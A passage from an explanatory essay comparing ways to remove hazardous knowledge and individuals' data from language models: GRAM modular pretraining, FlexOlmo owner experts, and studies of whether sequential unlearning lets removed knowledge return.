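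None of this gives a privacy team proof that the woman's influence is gone, because the teacher learned from her documents and the student learned from the teacher.

### Confining knowledge to a removable part

Filtering produces one model with one fixed set of abilities, so a developer that wants to offer virology to approved laboratories and withhold it from everyone else has to train two. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) tried to get both from a single training run, using a method they call GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules). The work came from AE Studio, a software company, in collaboration with Anthropic.

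GRAM adds a small group of extra neurons, called a module, to every layer for each hazardous subject. When the model trains on virology text, it uses its general parameters and the virology module together to predict the next word, but training mainly updates the module. The developer decides how often this text also updates the general parameters. Virology knowledge therefore collects mainly in the module, which the developer can delete after training or keep for a trusted customer.

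Their main test used models of 800 million parameters, trained on 16 billion tokens of general text and about 40 million tokens for each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialised code. Deleting a module removed knowledge of its subject nearly as well as never training on that subject, and performance on general text stayed close to that of a model trained on everything. When the researchers trained the models on text from the deleted subject, GRAM resisted recovery about as well as filtering did, while a standard unlearning method, applied after training, offered almost no resistance. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* notes that four modules allow 16 configurations from one training run, since each can be on or off.

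The researchers also removed the labels from half the training data, which is closer to real conditions. With filtering, the unlabelled virology text then reached the general model. GRAM trained on unlabelled text with every module switched on, and the relevant module absorbed much more of it than the others. Deleting that module therefore removed more virology knowledge than filtering did. This result is promising, but the labels were missing at random, whereas a real labelling system would probably miss the most unusual documents.

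Roland and colleagues trained GRAM at seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. As models grew, the ones without the virology module fell further behind a model of the same size trained on everything. They measured this gap by how far into its training the full model had reached the same level. Larger models without the module were still better at virology than smaller ones, so a very large one might know enough to be dangerous.

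Anthropic calls the results preliminary, has not applied the method to any of its production models and isn't sure it ever will. The tests measured how well models predict text, not whether they could help someone do something harmful. Some abilities may also be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate, the same difficulty Barez and colleagues raised about rebuilding a removed ability.

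### Parts for owners and parts for topics

Modular training looks like the best candidate for common ground, because a company could in principle assign a separate part of the model to each data owner and each hazardous subject. In *FlexOlmo*, Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) built a model with separate parts for data owners.

They start with a public model. Each data owner trains its own copy of certain layers, called an expert, on its private data, while everything inherited from the public model stays frozen. The owner then hands over the expert but keeps the data. A router, which has one row of numbers per expert, decides which experts process each piece of text. To withdraw an owner's data, the company deletes that owner's expert and its row. The other experts never trained on that data, so nothing in their parameters has to be undone.

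This guarantee is close to what a regulator would like. It is slightly weaker if the company uses an optional step that tunes the whole router on public text chosen to resemble each owner's data, because a withdrawn dataset may have influenced the router's remaining rows. The company could repeat the tuning without that dataset.

The full model has 37 billion parameters and combines the public part with seven experts. The separation reduced its performance only slightly. A smaller version with three experts averaged 47.8 across a range of tests, compared with 51.5 for a model trained on all the data together using about twice the computing. Text can still leak while an expert is in place. When Shi and colleagues gave the model the openings of 10,000 mathematical documents, it reproduced 0.7% of them almost word for word, compared with 0.1% for a public model that was not trained on them.

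The seven simulated "owners" are really subjects (news, creative writing, code, academic papers, educational text, mathematics and Reddit posts), so the results give some idea of whether removing an owner also removes an ability.

Coding is a discouraging case, because much of the model's coding ability would probably stay if the code owner left. The public model scored 1.1 on the coding tests. The expert trained on code scored 21.0 on its own, but the one trained on mathematics scored 15.8, presumably because mathematical web pages contain a lot of code or teach similar skills. News is similar. When Shi and colleagues removed the news expert, the model got worse at writing news, while other tasks were largely unaffected. But the public model, whose training text excluded news articles, already scored 76.0 on the news test, compared with 80.7 for the full model. Withdrawing the news data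 deletes it completely but only modestly reduces the model's ability to write news.

A hazardous subject is likely to be more scattered than either. Virology appears in academic papers, textbooks, Reddit threads and the public part, so a safety team would have to drop all of them.

Dividing a model by topic doesn't serve data owners well either. Suppose a GRAM virology module was trained on the woman's five documents. The company could delete the module and retrain it without them, processing 40 million tokens instead of 16 billion. But the general parameters may also have learned from her documents, because GRAM lets them learn from some virology text. This flexibility helps a safety team because it lets GRAM absorb text that nobody labelled, but it also means an auditor couldn't certify the deletion. FlexOlmo avoids this problem by keeping the parts strictly separate, which is possible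 because every owner knows which files are its own.

Most people also couldn't have their own part of the model. Shi and colleagues trained each expert on 50 billion tokens, while five documents might come to only a few thousand. In the GRAM experiment, about 99% of the training text went to the general part, where personal details from ordinary web pages would also end up.

It is more plausible that one method could serve both purposes where a few known institutions supply most of what a model knows about a hazardous subject. If ten laboratories each trained an expert module on unpublished virology data, the company could drop one module when a laboratory withdrew its consent, and all ten for customers it didn't trust. The model would still learn some virology from the public web, so the company would have to filter the public training data as well.

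### Do later deletions undo earlier removals?

If the company keeps separate methods, both still act on the same model. The safety team removes virology knowledge once, and the privacy team then changes the parameters every week or month. These repeated changes can erode knowledge the model should keep and bring back the knowledge that was removed.

Evidence on the first kind of damage has become more encouraging. *Protecting Privacy Through Approximating Optimal Parameters for Sequence Unlearning in Language Models* (2024) found that a model could no longer write acceptable text after unlearning ten successive batches with one older method, but still could with the paper's own method. In *MUSE*'s original tests, models tended to become less useful with each of four requests. *A mean teacher algorithm for unlearning of language models* (2025) repeated that experiment with a larger and more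 general set of retained text, and both its own method and a version of NPO kept the model useful. The earlier damage may therefore have come partly from a poor choice of retained data.

Protecting retained knowledge can still weaken forgetting. In *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning*, SimNPO's score on retained knowledge fell by 37.1% over four unlearning requests. Adding a term that keeps the forgotten material separate inside the model reduced that drop to 3.0%, but forgetting grew weaker with each request, and after four requests the two versions had similar overall scores. A weaker setting of the same term did worse than either, and the model's retained knowledge collapsed at the third request.

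The second kind of damage would worry a safety team more. *Avoiding Copyright Infringement via Large Language Model Unlearning* (2024) made two language models forget one book after another. In some later rounds, the models' output again became more similar to books they had already unlearned. The suggested cause is that each new request trains the model on unrelated text, which can bring back what earlier requests had suppressed.

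*Mitigating Sequential Reappearance in Diffusion Data-Point Unlearning* (2026) found the same with image generators. It also found that a deleted item was more likely to return later if a search immediately after the deletion turned up a slightly altered version that the model still handled well. This was true even among items that looked equally forgotten at the time.

Other experiments found lasting forgetting. In *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models* (2022), models of up to 2.7 billion parameters did not recover forgotten passages, and later passages took less training to remove, perhaps because they resembled the earlier ones. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) removed 400 TOFU questions in five rounds, and its model stayed close to a retrained one throughout. In *Forgetting-MarI* (2025), models unlearned with a version of gradient ascent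 tended to relearn earlier material over three rounds, but models unlearned with the paper's own method did not. Whether forgotten material returns seems to depend heavily on the method.

These experiments repeated one kind of request, so the Wikipedia test in *Deep Ignorance* is probably the closest guide for a company that removes a hazard and then handles deletions. In that test, training on ordinary text undid circuit breaking, but models that had never learned the subject had no hazardous knowledge to recover. Most deletion methods also train the model on ordinary text, through a retention term. A series of deletions could therefore gradually bring back hazardous knowledge that the safety team had only suppressed, though each deletion involves much less training than the test did.

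The company can reduce the risk by leaving the parameters unchanged between retrainings and handling individual requests with filters or gates. If it edits the parameters, the safety team has to repeat its recovery tests after each round or apply the hazard removal again as the last step. Neither is easy to fit into a one-month deadline.

### What each choice costs

| Choice | What compliance gives up | What safety gives up |
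|---|---|---|
| One method built for deletion | Little, if the company can afford it | Reach beyond the listed examples, and resistance to recovery |
| One method built for capability removal | Precision, the retrained reference and the audit trail | Little |
| Separate methods | Shared tests, software and effort | The same, plus new recovery tests after each round of deletions |
| Modular training | Any guarantee for data in the general part | Whatever the general part learned about the subject, and hazards that nobody gave a module |

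The loss of reach in the first row is large. A deletion method given WMDP's biology forget set would remove the influence of its 24,453 documents. *Deep Ignorance* used the same set only as a source of search terms, and its strict filter removed 8.42% of the main training data, which would be nearly 17 million documents in a collection of 200 million. The Korean experiment shows the loss of resistance, since the model that copied the reference's outputs did what a deletion method aims for but was still easy to retrain.

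The second row serves compliance less well than it may appear to. Judging by the final training stage, the classifier in *Deep Ignorance* would have restored nearly half of what the strict filter removed. A safety team can accept that loss, but a company answering the woman's request would be discarding the work of many strangers. Its comparison model would lack the whole subject, which makes it the wrong reference for her claim. The record would show that the company had removed virology, but she would have no way to tell whether it had also removed her phone number.

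Separate methods are expensive mainly because they duplicate work, some of which is avoidable. Both teams have to search the same training data, one by person or owner and the other by subject. The *Deep Ignorance* filter went through its whole collection in about a day and a half on 80 graphics processors. A single pass could catalogue each document's source and subject, and the company could use that catalogue to assign shards, train modules, filter out hazards and find the woman's five documents. The company would have to build the catalogue before training, because shards and filters can't be added to a finished model.
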